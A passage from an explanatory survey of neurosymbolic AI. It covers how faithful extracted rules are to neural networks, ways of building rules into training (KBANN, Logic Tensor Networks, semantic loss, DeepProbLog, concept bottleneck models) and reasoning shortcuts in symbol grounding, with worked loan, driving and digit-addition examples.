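However, a long rule set isn't necessarily a faithful one. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, compared extractors on small networks. On the MAGIC dataset, the older method ECLAIRE, which extracts rules layer by layer, needed 392 conjunctions on average to reach a fidelity of 87.4%. NeuroLogic reached 90.8% with six, and both methods had an accuracy of 84.6%. NeuroLogic picks out the units that respond most selectively to each class, writes rules about those units, and then describes each unit in terms of the inputs. Fidelity has to be traded against length only when the search is good enough to find the best rules of a given size, and ECLAIRE's clearly wasn't. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers which already find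 optimal decision trees could run this search for extraction, using the network's outputs in place of the true labels.

Accuracy cannot replace either measure. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 94% accurate can disagree on as many as 12% of cases. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports that rules extracted from a network with one hidden layer are about 94% accurate, and mistakenly treats this as a demonstration of high fidelity. It would also be a mistake to infer accuracy from fidelity. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely matched a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but predicted the costs themselves less accurately than the network did.

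### Why 95% fidelity doesn't settle a particular decision

Suppose a bank extracts rules from a network with 95% fidelity and applies them to 1,000 applicants. The rules and the network disagree on about 50 of them. The bank can identify those applicants by running both, but agreement on the rest doesn't show that the rules describe how the network computed its outputs.

The rule "approve anyone with a permanent job, refuse everyone else" had a fidelity of 98% when few applicants had both a job and a missed payment. The rule and the network both refuse an applicant with a missed payment and no permanent job. Under the rule, the reason is the lack of a permanent job. But if the applicant finds one and applies again, the network still refuses because of the missed payment.

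In J-Miner, the rules' fidelity, meaning how often they agreed with the classifier, rose even though they reflected its reasons less accurately. Gao and colleagues kept the rules fixed but replaced the classifier's internal variables with a small separate model's guesses at them. In the version with the highest fidelity, average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 93.3%, although the guesses were right about all 16 variables for only 17% of texts.

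Average fidelity can also hide the cases that matter most. People tend to contest decisions they believe are wrong, and extracted rules are least reliable where the network is wrong. Towell and Shavlik found that on splice junctions, MofN's rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when the network was right, but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. TREPAN's promoter results suggest a similar pattern. The network was wrong on 9.4% of sequences and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. With two classes, a disagreement means exactly one of them is wrong, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, about 3.8%. The tree therefore reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes. J-Miner did better, following the classifier on 66.2% of its 281 errors, still far below its overall fidelity.

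A bank might hope to check each extracted rule against the network for every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, with either ordinary if-then rules or M-of-N rules. One counterexample refutes a rule, but in the worst case every known method of confirming one takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt at such checks, though Craven and Shavlik credit Sebastian Thrun with a way to check M-of-N rules in 1995. Most extraction methods only measure how often the rules agree with the network on a sample of inputs. Verified explanations include a proof about the network itself, but usually for only one decision at a time.

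### Using approximate rules to find bias

Supporters of extraction can reply that a developer looking for faults doesn't need a guarantee for each decision. A rough summary of the whole model can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice by checking cases one at a time, and the developer can then test for that pattern in the model itself.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extracted rules from four BERT-family language models in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. They gave each model sentences of the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and recorded whether it preferred "she" or "he" for the blank. Their tool, TREPAC, fitted small decision trees to the answers. Occupation affected the answers more than birthplace or period of birth. The most frequent rule was that a nurse is female, followed by rules that industrialists, footballers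 and boxers are male. A tree with just three internal nodes was enough to show the gender bias in RoBERTa-base, one of the four models.

TREPAC also comes with a guarantee, of a type known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC). If a tree matches the model on every sampled sentence, the required number of samples is

m ≥ (1/t) × ln(N × t / d)

where t is the disagreement that the user will tolerate, d is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and N is the number of possible trees. Ozaki and colleagues set t to 0.2 and d to 0.1. For trees with three nodes they put N at 3²², which gives 124 sentences. With a probability of at least 90%, a tree that fits those sentences disagrees with the model on at most 20% of sentences drawn in the same way. This is a statement about the average, so the tree could be wrong about every violinist and still satisfy it.

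The guarantee was hardly needed here, because the template allows only 360 different sentences, fewer than the 546 samples that the largest setting called for. Running the model on all 360 would have given the exact fidelity, and it is also an easy way to confirm the bias without the tree. The argument for approximate rules is strongest in cases like this one, where a bias that appears in the rules can be checked on the model itself. A small tree that shows no bias doesn't establish that the model is unbiased, because the tree may have left out a rare group.

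Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on the words their rules pointed to. They deleted the words behind the variable that contributed most to a rule's decision and checked whether the classifier's score changed as the rule predicted. It did so about 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of words at random. In one toxic comment, removing "dark" and "shameless" reversed the classification.

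### Signs that an extraction has failed

A rule count that climbs steeply with the number of inputs suggests that the rules are in the wrong form for what the network computes, as with the 252 conjunctions for a 5-of-10 unit. A size limit can hide this problem. TREPAN's trees could not exceed 15 nodes, so a network that was hard to describe would produce a tree with low fidelity instead of a large tree. Depth is also a problem. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted ordinary decision trees to networks' behaviour around single inputs, and found that fidelity levelled off or fell once the networks had two or three hidden layers.

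Rules that change from one run to the next are another warning sign, because they may depend more on the random sample than on the network. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE produced 392 conjunctions, give or take about 74 between runs. NeuroLogic produced six every time, though not necessarily the same six. A careful user would repeat the extraction several times and trust only the rules that recur.

Fidelity also tends to drop near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input alters the prediction. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested simple local substitutes for a neural network at 50 points close to its boundary. In the region nearest each point, the average squared disagreement between substitute and network was about twice the overall figure (0.109 against 0.054). AtomEx has the same weakness. Most of the images in its main test were easy to tell apart from the class in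 question. When Tredowicz and colleagues used only images from the five classes that the network treats as most similar, fidelity fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. If a bank reports only overall fidelity, an applicant whose score was close to the cut-off won't know that their explanation is less likely to match the network's behaviour.

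## Building rules and reasoning into the model

A bank that is still designing its loan network can write a rule first and build the network around it. How much the rule helps to explain a later decision depends on how long it stays in use. KBANN uses rules to set up a network before training, but training may then override them. Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss apply rules throughout training but not afterwards. DeepProbLog still uses the rules to compute the answer for every new input.

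### KBANN: rules as a starting point

KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik describe in full in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), translates each rule into a unit. Each condition in the rule gets a link to that unit, with weight ω if the condition must be true and −ω if it must be false. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. The unit's threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. The unit subtracts this threshold from the weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an S-shaped function that returns a value between 0 and 1.

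For the rule "approve if the applicant has a permanent job and no missed payment", P is 1 and the threshold is 2:

| Permanent job | Missed payment | Sum minus threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | yes | 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| no | no | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| no | yes | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0.002 |

The unit gives the correct output in all four rows before any training. KBANN then adds links with a weight of zero so that the network can learn to use features the rules leave out. It shifts every weight by a small random amount and trains the network in the usual way.

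One test used 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. The experts' rules alone recognised none of the promoters. A KBANN network built from those rules needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. With very few examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's, but this advantage shrank as the training set grew. On splice junctions, the ordinary network was about two points better with the largest training set, possibly because the rules kept KBANN close to the experts' incomplete theory.

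The rules don't have to be correct, but some errors do more harm than others. Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN still beat an ordinary network after they added one irrelevant condition for every two already in the promoter rules. When they instead reversed 30% of the conditions, KBANN did worse than the ordinary network.

The original rules become an unreliable explanation of the network once training begins, because training can change the weights. Suppose it moves the loan unit's weight for a missed payment from −4 to −1. An applicant with a permanent job and a missed payment then scores 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, which gives an output of 0.73, so the unit approves an applicant its rule would refuse. Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, which would make trained networks easier to interpret, but they didn't use it in these experiments. They did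 freeze some units that encoded definitions in the splice-junction network, so the original rules stayed accurate for those units. For the other units, a reader has to extract the rules again with a method such as MofN.

### Logic Tensor Networks

A developer can keep a rule in force for longer by making it part of the network's training objective. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) proposed one way to do this in *Logic Tensor Networks*, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) gave a fuller account under the same main title.

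In their logic, every formula has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A property such as "approved" is a neural network that takes an applicant's data and returns a degree of truth, and words like "and" and "not" become arithmetic operations. Labelled examples can also be written as formulas, such as "every application in this list is approved". Training adjusts the weights to make the whole set of formulas as true as possible. *sLTN* (2026), which extends the method to structured data, describes this as turning learning into "maximum satisfiability".

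A rule about all applicants needs a single degree of truth. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which uses loan applications as an example, gives this formula:

truth of "for all" = 1 − ((1/n) × Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the rule's degree of truth for applicant i, n is the number of applicants, and p sets the strictness. Suppose three applicants have missed a payment, and the rule that such applicants should be refused has degrees of truth 1, 1 and 0.4 for them. The overall truth is 0.80 with p = 1, 0.65 with p = 2 and 0.46 with p = 10. As p increases, it approaches the lowest individual value. But with p = 2 and 10,000 applicants, a network can break the rule completely for one of them and the overall truth can still be 0.99.

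### Semantic loss

Degrees of truth have another weakness, which is that they can depend on how someone words a rule. In a common version of this logic, "and" means multiplication, so a statement that is 0.5 true becomes 0.25 true when joined to itself, although "A and A" means the same as "A". In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) avoid this by treating the network's outputs as probabilities. Their penalty is the same for any two logically equivalent formulas:

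L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ (∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pᵢ))

The sum covers every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies the rule α. The first product runs over the outputs that are true in each combination, and the second over those that are false. The penalty is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule, if each output is drawn independently.

Take the rule "exactly one of three outputs is true" and a network that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

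| True output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Second only | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Third only | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.582 |

The loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The remaining probability of 0.418 belongs to combinations in which no output is true or more than one is. The formula includes these combinations because it treats the outputs as separate yes-or-no events, even though their three probabilities happen to add up to 1. If the network becomes more confident and gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.20, whether or not the output with probability 0.9 is the correct one.

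This penalty needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images. It was 78.5% accurate when trained on those alone, and 98.4% accurate when semantic loss was also applied to the unlabelled images. Logic accounts for only part of the improvement, because an older penalty that simply discourages uncertain predictions reached 96.3%. When all the images were labelled, semantic loss made almost no difference.

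In their harder test, the network had to find the shortest route between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. The more demanding rule in this test required the output to form a valid path between those points. Of the 1,600 examples, 60% were for training.

| Test results (%) | Outputs that form a valid path | Entire route correct | Individual connections correct |
|---|---|---|---|
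| Without semantic loss | 7.0 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| With semantic loss | 69.9 | 28.5 | 83.1 |

Valid paths became ten times as common, but the accuracy of individual connections fell slightly. About three in ten outputs still broke the rule.

### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish between encouraging a model to comply with a rule and forcing it to. A penalty for breaking the rule is one term in the training loss, so training can accept a violation if it improves the fit to the data by more than the penalty. Training also calculates the penalty only for the inputs it uses, so no part of the system checks the rule for a new applicant.

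Enforcing a rule requires something that runs alongside the network and checks, repairs or rejects its outputs. For software agents and robots, this is called a shield. A bank could write a one-line program that refuses every applicant with a 1 in the missed-payment column, whatever the network's score. No such applicant would get a loan, but the program couldn't detect a wrong entry in the column.

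A penalty also leaves no reasoning to inspect. It may have influenced every weight in the network, but no step of the finished computation applies the rule. If the loan network refuses someone with a missed payment, the bank can't tell whether the penalty caused the refusal or the network would have refused anyway because of some other feature. The bank could query a trained Logic Tensor Network for how true the rule is, but the result would measure how well the outputs agree with the rule, not how the network arrived at them.

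### DeepProbLog: keeping the reasoner

DeepProbLog uses the same kind of sum as semantic loss, but uses it to compute the answer. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DeepProbLog* as an extension of ProbLog, a programming language for rules about uncertain facts. A ProbLog programmer states how probable each fact is, and DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. According to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), DeepProbLog's rules can be more expressive than those of semantic loss, which is limited to propositional logic. A DeepProbLog rule can contain variables, so one rule can cover any pair of images.

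The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. A network reads each image and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A single rule defines the sum, and the probability of a sum s is a total over all pairs of digits that add up to it:

P(sum = s) = Σ P(first = i) × P(second = j), over all i + j = s

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) work through a case in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, the extended version of their paper. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, these figures are 0.2 and 0.6. Only two pairs add up to 1, so the probability that the sum is 1 is

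0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The network can learn from sums without labels for individual digits. Suppose the correct sum in this example is 1. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.6 times that amount, while the same increase for a 1 raises it by only 0.2 times that amount. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards reading the first image as a 0. Repeating this over thousands of pairs can teach it to recognise all ten digits.

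Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums. They tested both on 5,000 pairs.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network, accuracy (%) | DeepProbLog, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |

With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs (a spread of 25 points either way). The ordinary network was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't given the rules of addition, but supplying such rules is the purpose of DeepProbLog. Manhaeve and colleagues also reused the digit reader they had trained on single-digit sums in a program for adding two-digit numbers. Without further training, it got 93.4% of the sums right, compared with 60.9% for an ordinary network trained on 15,000 two-digit examples.

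Because the system still uses the rule when it runs, a user can follow how it reached an answer. In the example, the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.50. Reading the images as 0 and 1 contributes 0.48 of that, and reading them as 1 and 0 contributes the other 0.02. A user can also correct a step. If they can see that the second image is a 0, they can set the probability of a 0 for that image to 1. The probability of a sum of 1 then drops to 0.1, and the probability of a sum of 0 rises to 0.8.

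This trace covers only the addition. It doesn't show why the network gave the first image a 0.8 probability of being a 0, which may be due to the shape of the stroke or a smudge. Marra and colleagues make the same point about hybrid systems in general, and suggest separate methods for analysing the neural part. A correct sum also doesn't prove that the network's "0" means zero, since some wrong readings satisfy the rules too.

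### Concept bottleneck models

Few tasks have a rule as exact as addition. A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, but may not be able to write down how they combine. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) propose *Concept Bottleneck Models* for such cases. The first part of the model, g, predicts named concepts from the image x. The second part, f, predicts the grade from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept's label.

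The two parts can be trained separately or together. In joint training, the model minimises the error on the final task plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ lets the model adjust the concepts to suit the task.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Using readable concepts reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the X-rays. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441, and one of them needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

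The concepts also gave some protection against misleading clues. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, while the best bottleneck models' was 48.2%. That is still poor, but it suggests that the bottleneck models relied less on the background.

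Labelling is the main burden, because the original design needs concept labels for every training image (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). Newer versions use pretrained language and vision models to supply the concepts, but Marra and colleagues warn that these models can pass on their own errors. Looking for the concepts in an existing network is no substitute. Koh and colleagues tried to read them from the ordinary X-ray network's internal values, and their typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

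A radiologist can read the predicted concepts, change one and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's predictions with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, and they would make some mistakes. In a joint model with a very small λ, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate because the units did not match the concepts closely enough.

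In the X-ray model, f is a small neural network with three layers. The trace therefore stops at the ten concepts, and a reader can see that the model detected bone spurs but not how much they counted towards the grade. The bird model is easier to follow because its second part adds up weighted concept scores. When Koh and colleagues tried this simpler form on the X-rays, correcting concepts helped less, and they couldn't explain why. Where a written policy exists, a developer could use it as the second part, which would make every step after the concepts readable. Even when the second part is a small network, rules are much easier to extract from its ten inputs than from a network that takes in thousands of pixels.

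### The cost of exact reasoning

Adding up the combinations that satisfy a rule is quick for three outputs or two digits. The general problem, weighted model counting, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. The four-by-four grid has 24 connections, each either on the route or not, which already gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations.

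Semantic loss and DeepProbLog usually avoid listing every combination of truth values that satisfies the rule by compiling the rule into a circuit, in which "and" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, and the system can reuse the circuit when the probabilities change. For digit addition, DeepProbLog needs 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. Manhaeve and colleagues report that preparing a circuit took 0.01 seconds for digit addition and 1.3 seconds for their largest program, a simplified game of poker. But Marra and colleagues note that a circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the rule, in which case compiling it may be impossible.

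One way around this is to search for solutions without first writing out the complete formula. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) shows how to do this for DeepProbLog programs with a "logic oracle", a procedure that guides the search. Suppose the system is computing the probability that the digits in two images add up to 8. Once it determines that a 9 in the first image rules this out, it can skip all ten pairs that begin with a 9.

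The search can also stop early and still give a guarantee. In the earlier example, where the correct sum is 1, suppose the system has examined only the pairs in which the first image is a 0. It has found a probability of 0.48, and the remaining pairs have a combined probability of 0.2, so the true value must lie between 0.48 and 0.68. If the user only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.4, the system can stop there.

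Other approximations lack such guarantees. Some systems examine only a random sample of combinations. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the reasoning. This makes repeated queries fast, but the network's answers have no derivation that a user could follow. Marra and colleagues suggest that rough estimates are often good enough during training, whereas certifying an output may need much more computation.

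Marra and colleagues' main example of a larger task is protein design. A designer may need a protein with a certain electric charge, certain amino acids at particular positions and a limit on how many of each kind it contains. Purely neural methods struggle to meet such combinations of requirements reliably. Marra and colleagues describe a hybrid system that one of them helped to build. During training, it avoids the full count by considering each amino acid given the others, and it can train on examples with several thousand interacting amino acids. It then produces the final design with an exact solver that takes the designer's requirements into account. This is good evidence that hybrids can be trained at scale, but the paper gives no figures for how often the designs work.

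### Language models with solvers and proof checkers

Many of the most capable hybrids of 2025 and 2026 join a language model to an existing symbolic program. Marra and colleagues note that developers of leading models now use solvers and proof checkers both during training and when the models are running. A checker used only in training acts like a penalty and guarantees nothing about the model's later answers, while one that examines each answer acts like a shield and can reject those that fail.

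Marra and colleagues give two prominent examples: AlphaProof, a system for mathematical reasoning, and agents that write proofs for the checker Lean. The model proposes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker rejects the proof, the model can try again.

Suppose someone gives a model the loan formula, approve ↔ (permanent job ∧ ¬missed payment), and asks it to prove that a missed payment always leads to refusal. The model could assume that the bank approved an applicant with a missed payment and show that this contradicts the formula, or it could check all four combinations of job and payment history. Lean will accept either argument once it is written in Lean's language, and a reader can use either one to understand why the statement is true.

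Neither proof shows why the model proposed it. The model may have memorized a similar proof, or generated many others that failed. DeepProbLog computes the sum from the digits, so its trace shows how it got its answer. But Lean checks only the finished proof, and would accept the same text from a student or from a program that combined symbols at random.

The certificate also covers only the formal statement. If the bank's policy concerns missed payments in the past year and the model translates this as the past month, the proof can be valid without applying to the actual policy. The same problem arises when a language model turns a question into constraints for a solver. We can check the solver's steps from the constraints to the answer, but that check doesn't show whether the neural network translated the question correctly.

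A valid proof may be all a mathematician needs, but a refused loan applicant needs to know what in the application led to the refusal. A proof about the lending policy can't show that unless the system that made the decision applied the policy.

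## Checking that learned concepts mean what they are called

Suppose a network looks at a dashcam image and predicts two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian". A written rule then decides what the car does:

stop ↔ (red light ∨ pedestrian)

Developers usually train such a system only on the correct action for each image, because labelling every concept is expensive. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe how this can go wrong. The network may learn to report a red light whenever it detects either a red light or a pedestrian:

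| What is on the road | Correct concepts | What the network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | red light, pedestrian | red light | stop |

Every action is correct, so task accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But if the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation will be a red light that isn't there. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the rules and gives correct answers even though its concepts don't match their names. The loan formula has the same structure, since the bank refuses anyone who missed a payment or lacks a permanent job. A network that reads both facts from scanned documents could also confuse them.

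The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Because the network never reports a pedestrian, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road. A verifier could prove that the ambulance never drives on while "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be worthless because "pedestrian" is never true in this network.

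### Counting shortcuts by hand

In a small example from Marra and colleagues, a network reads three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. Labelling every image 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

To find every other solution, let h(n) be the network's reading of the digit n. Assume that the network reads each image separately, always reads the same digit the same way, and trains on every sum up to 9. Then 0 + 0 = 0 forces h(0) to be 0. Because 1 + 1 = 2, h(2) must be twice h(1), and continuing gives h(9) = 9 × h(1). No reading can be above 9, so h(1) is either 0 or 1. That leaves two mappings, the correct one and one that maps every digit to 0. One labelled image of any digit except 0 distinguishes them.

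The formal definition works the same way. Let g stand for the true concepts in an input, α for the mapping from true concepts to the ones the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. A mapping α is a shortcut if it differs from the correct mapping and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Every mapping that satisfies this condition is a shortcut, except the correct one. In the driving example, the empty road must map to itself, because no other situation leads to "go". Each of the three situations that lead to "stop" can map to any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings satisfy the condition and 26 of them are shortcuts. More data would not rule out any shortcuts, since all 26 give the right action in every possible situation.

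Marconato and colleagues point out that this count depends on the rules, the data and the mappings the network can learn, but not on how the system reasons. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks can therefore learn the same shortcuts on the same task. The count covers only networks that always assign the same concepts to the same situation. A network can also mix shortcuts, for example by giving two wrong readings a probability of 0.5 each. In systems such as DeepProbLog, such mixtures can arise only if the count is above zero.

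Restricting each network's input also reduces the number of possible mappings. In the driving example, only the correct mapping would remain if one network received only the traffic lights and another received only the people. But a developer would first have to cut these objects out of each image, by hand or with a detector that makes its own mistakes.

### When the rules and data settle the meaning

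Suppose a network that adds digits trains on two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are ten ways to read 4 and 5 so that they add up to 9, and six ways to read 3 and 2 so that they add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit both examples. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3 and therefore 2, which leaves only the correct mapping.

Some ambiguities come from symmetry, where concepts can trade places without breaking any rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies when the rules leave only one mapping from network outputs to concepts. In one of its examples, four outputs stand for the numbers 0 to 3, with each number used once. The first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight mappings satisfy these rules, because the two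 pairs of numbers can trade places and each pair can be reversed. Labelling one output leaves two mappings, and also labelling an output from the other pair leaves one.

Takemura and colleagues prove that if only one mapping fits, swapping any two concepts must break a rule. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, three outputs might stand for 0, 1 and 2, where each must be one more than the output before it and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but the sequences 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all fit. Nobody has found a general condition that guarantees a single mapping, so developers have to check each task separately. In the worst case, this is as hard as checking an extracted rule against a ReLU network (both problems are co-NP-complete).

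Small tasks are still quick to check. The benchmark suite rsbench (Bortolotti et al., 2024) collects tasks prone to shortcuts. In its MNIST-EvenOdd task, the network learns from the sums of digit pairs that are either both even or both odd. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the network reads 6 as x, it must read 0 as 6 − x, 4 as 10 − x, 8 as x + 2 and 2 as 8 − x. All of these are valid digits only when x is from 1 to 6, so there are six ways to read the even digits. The odd pairs (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9) also allow six, which gives 36 mappings, of which 35 are shortcuts.

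Takemura and colleagues' solver also finds 35. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives 49, which appears to be too high. Its list of training pairs also misprints 1 + 9 = 10 as 7 + 9 = 10.

If each digit must have a different reading, only one of the 35 shortcuts remains. It adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the others. Every training pair has one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or above, so the two changes cancel and the sum stays correct.

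Takemura and colleagues ran their solver on eight rsbench tasks, and each run took about half a second or less. The four digit tasks had between 1 and 35 shortcuts. On the other four, two about visual patterns and two about driving, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. But it worked from only two to eight invented examples for each of those four, and a full training set might rule out many of the shortcuts.

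### Checking a trained system

Before training, a developer can estimate the number of possible mappings with countrss, a tool in rsbench that turns the conditions on a mapping into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. If the correct mapping is the only one, a system such as DeepProbLog that fits the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts, provided that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. Otherwise, someone has to check what the concepts mean.

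The most direct check is to label the concepts in a small random sample of inputs and compare the labels with the network's concept predictions. Concept accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct, and developers should publish it separately from task accuracy. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two accuracies as its main sign of a shortcut.

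Accuracy can be misleading for rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in 5% of images, a network that never reports one is 95% accurate on that concept. The F1 score avoids this by combining the share of the network's reports of a concept that are correct with the share of the concept's true occurrences that the network finds. A network that never reports a pedestrian has an F1 score of 0 for that concept. Researchers usually average the scores over all concepts so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

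Another measure, concept collapse, is the share of possible concepts that the network never reports. It is 0.9 for a digit reader that calls every digit 0. A low score doesn't mean the concepts are correct, because the reader that swaps digits in pairs, such as 0 with 5, scores 0 even though all its readings are wrong.

Testing without concept labels can still expose a shortcut if the test uses new combinations. The swapping reader reads 2 and 3 as 7 and 8, so it returns 15 instead of 5. But it reads 2 and 5 as 7 and 0, which still gives the correct sum of 7. A test therefore needs many different combinations, particularly ones missing from the training data.

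A developer without concept labels can also train several networks and compare them. If they all give the right answers but disagree about a concept, at least one has learned a shortcut. If they agree, they may still all have learned the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains a group of networks to disagree wherever the rules allow it and then averages their predictions. The averaged predictions have low confidence for "red light" and "pedestrian" but high confidence for "green light". Bears doesn't remove the shortcut, and it requires training five to ten networks instead of one, but users can see which concepts to distrust and developers can see which ones to label first.

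### What the remedies achieve and cost

Adding a rule requires no new labels. If the driving system is also given the rule that red and green lights never appear together, it can't label a pedestrian as a red light in a scene where it has detected a green one. The training images must include such scenes, and an expert has to think of the rule. The addition task has no rule left to add because its rules are already complete.

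A second task can also narrow the possibilities, but it requires a second set of labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a network to predict both the sum and the product of two digits. For 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, this reduces the 60 mappings to four, not to only the correct one as they state. The network can still swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both, because sums and products don't depend on the order of the digits. Adding a third task, predicting whether the first digit is larger, leaves only the correct mapping.

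Andolfi and Giunchiglia use a small number of concept labels more efficiently. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

P(concept c) = exp(−d_c) / Σ exp(−d_k)

Here d_c is the squared distance to the prototype for c, and the sum runs over all the competing concepts. If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "8", with the others far away, the probability of "3" is about 0.88. The network is trained to classify the labelled examples correctly and to follow the rules on the unlabelled ones. Resemblance to the labelled examples also guides learning on the unlabelled images, whereas an ordinary network learns from those images only through the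 rules and the final answers.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this method with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The last three columns give the average F1 score for concepts, in percent:

| Remedy | What it requires | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | A second network that redraws the image from the concepts | 7 | 1 | 5 |
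| Entropy | A training term that favours using all the concepts | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Partial labelling | A label on every image of a 4 or a 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| These three together | All of the above | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Pretraining | One labelled image per digit and over 150 altered copies | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Prototypes | One labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

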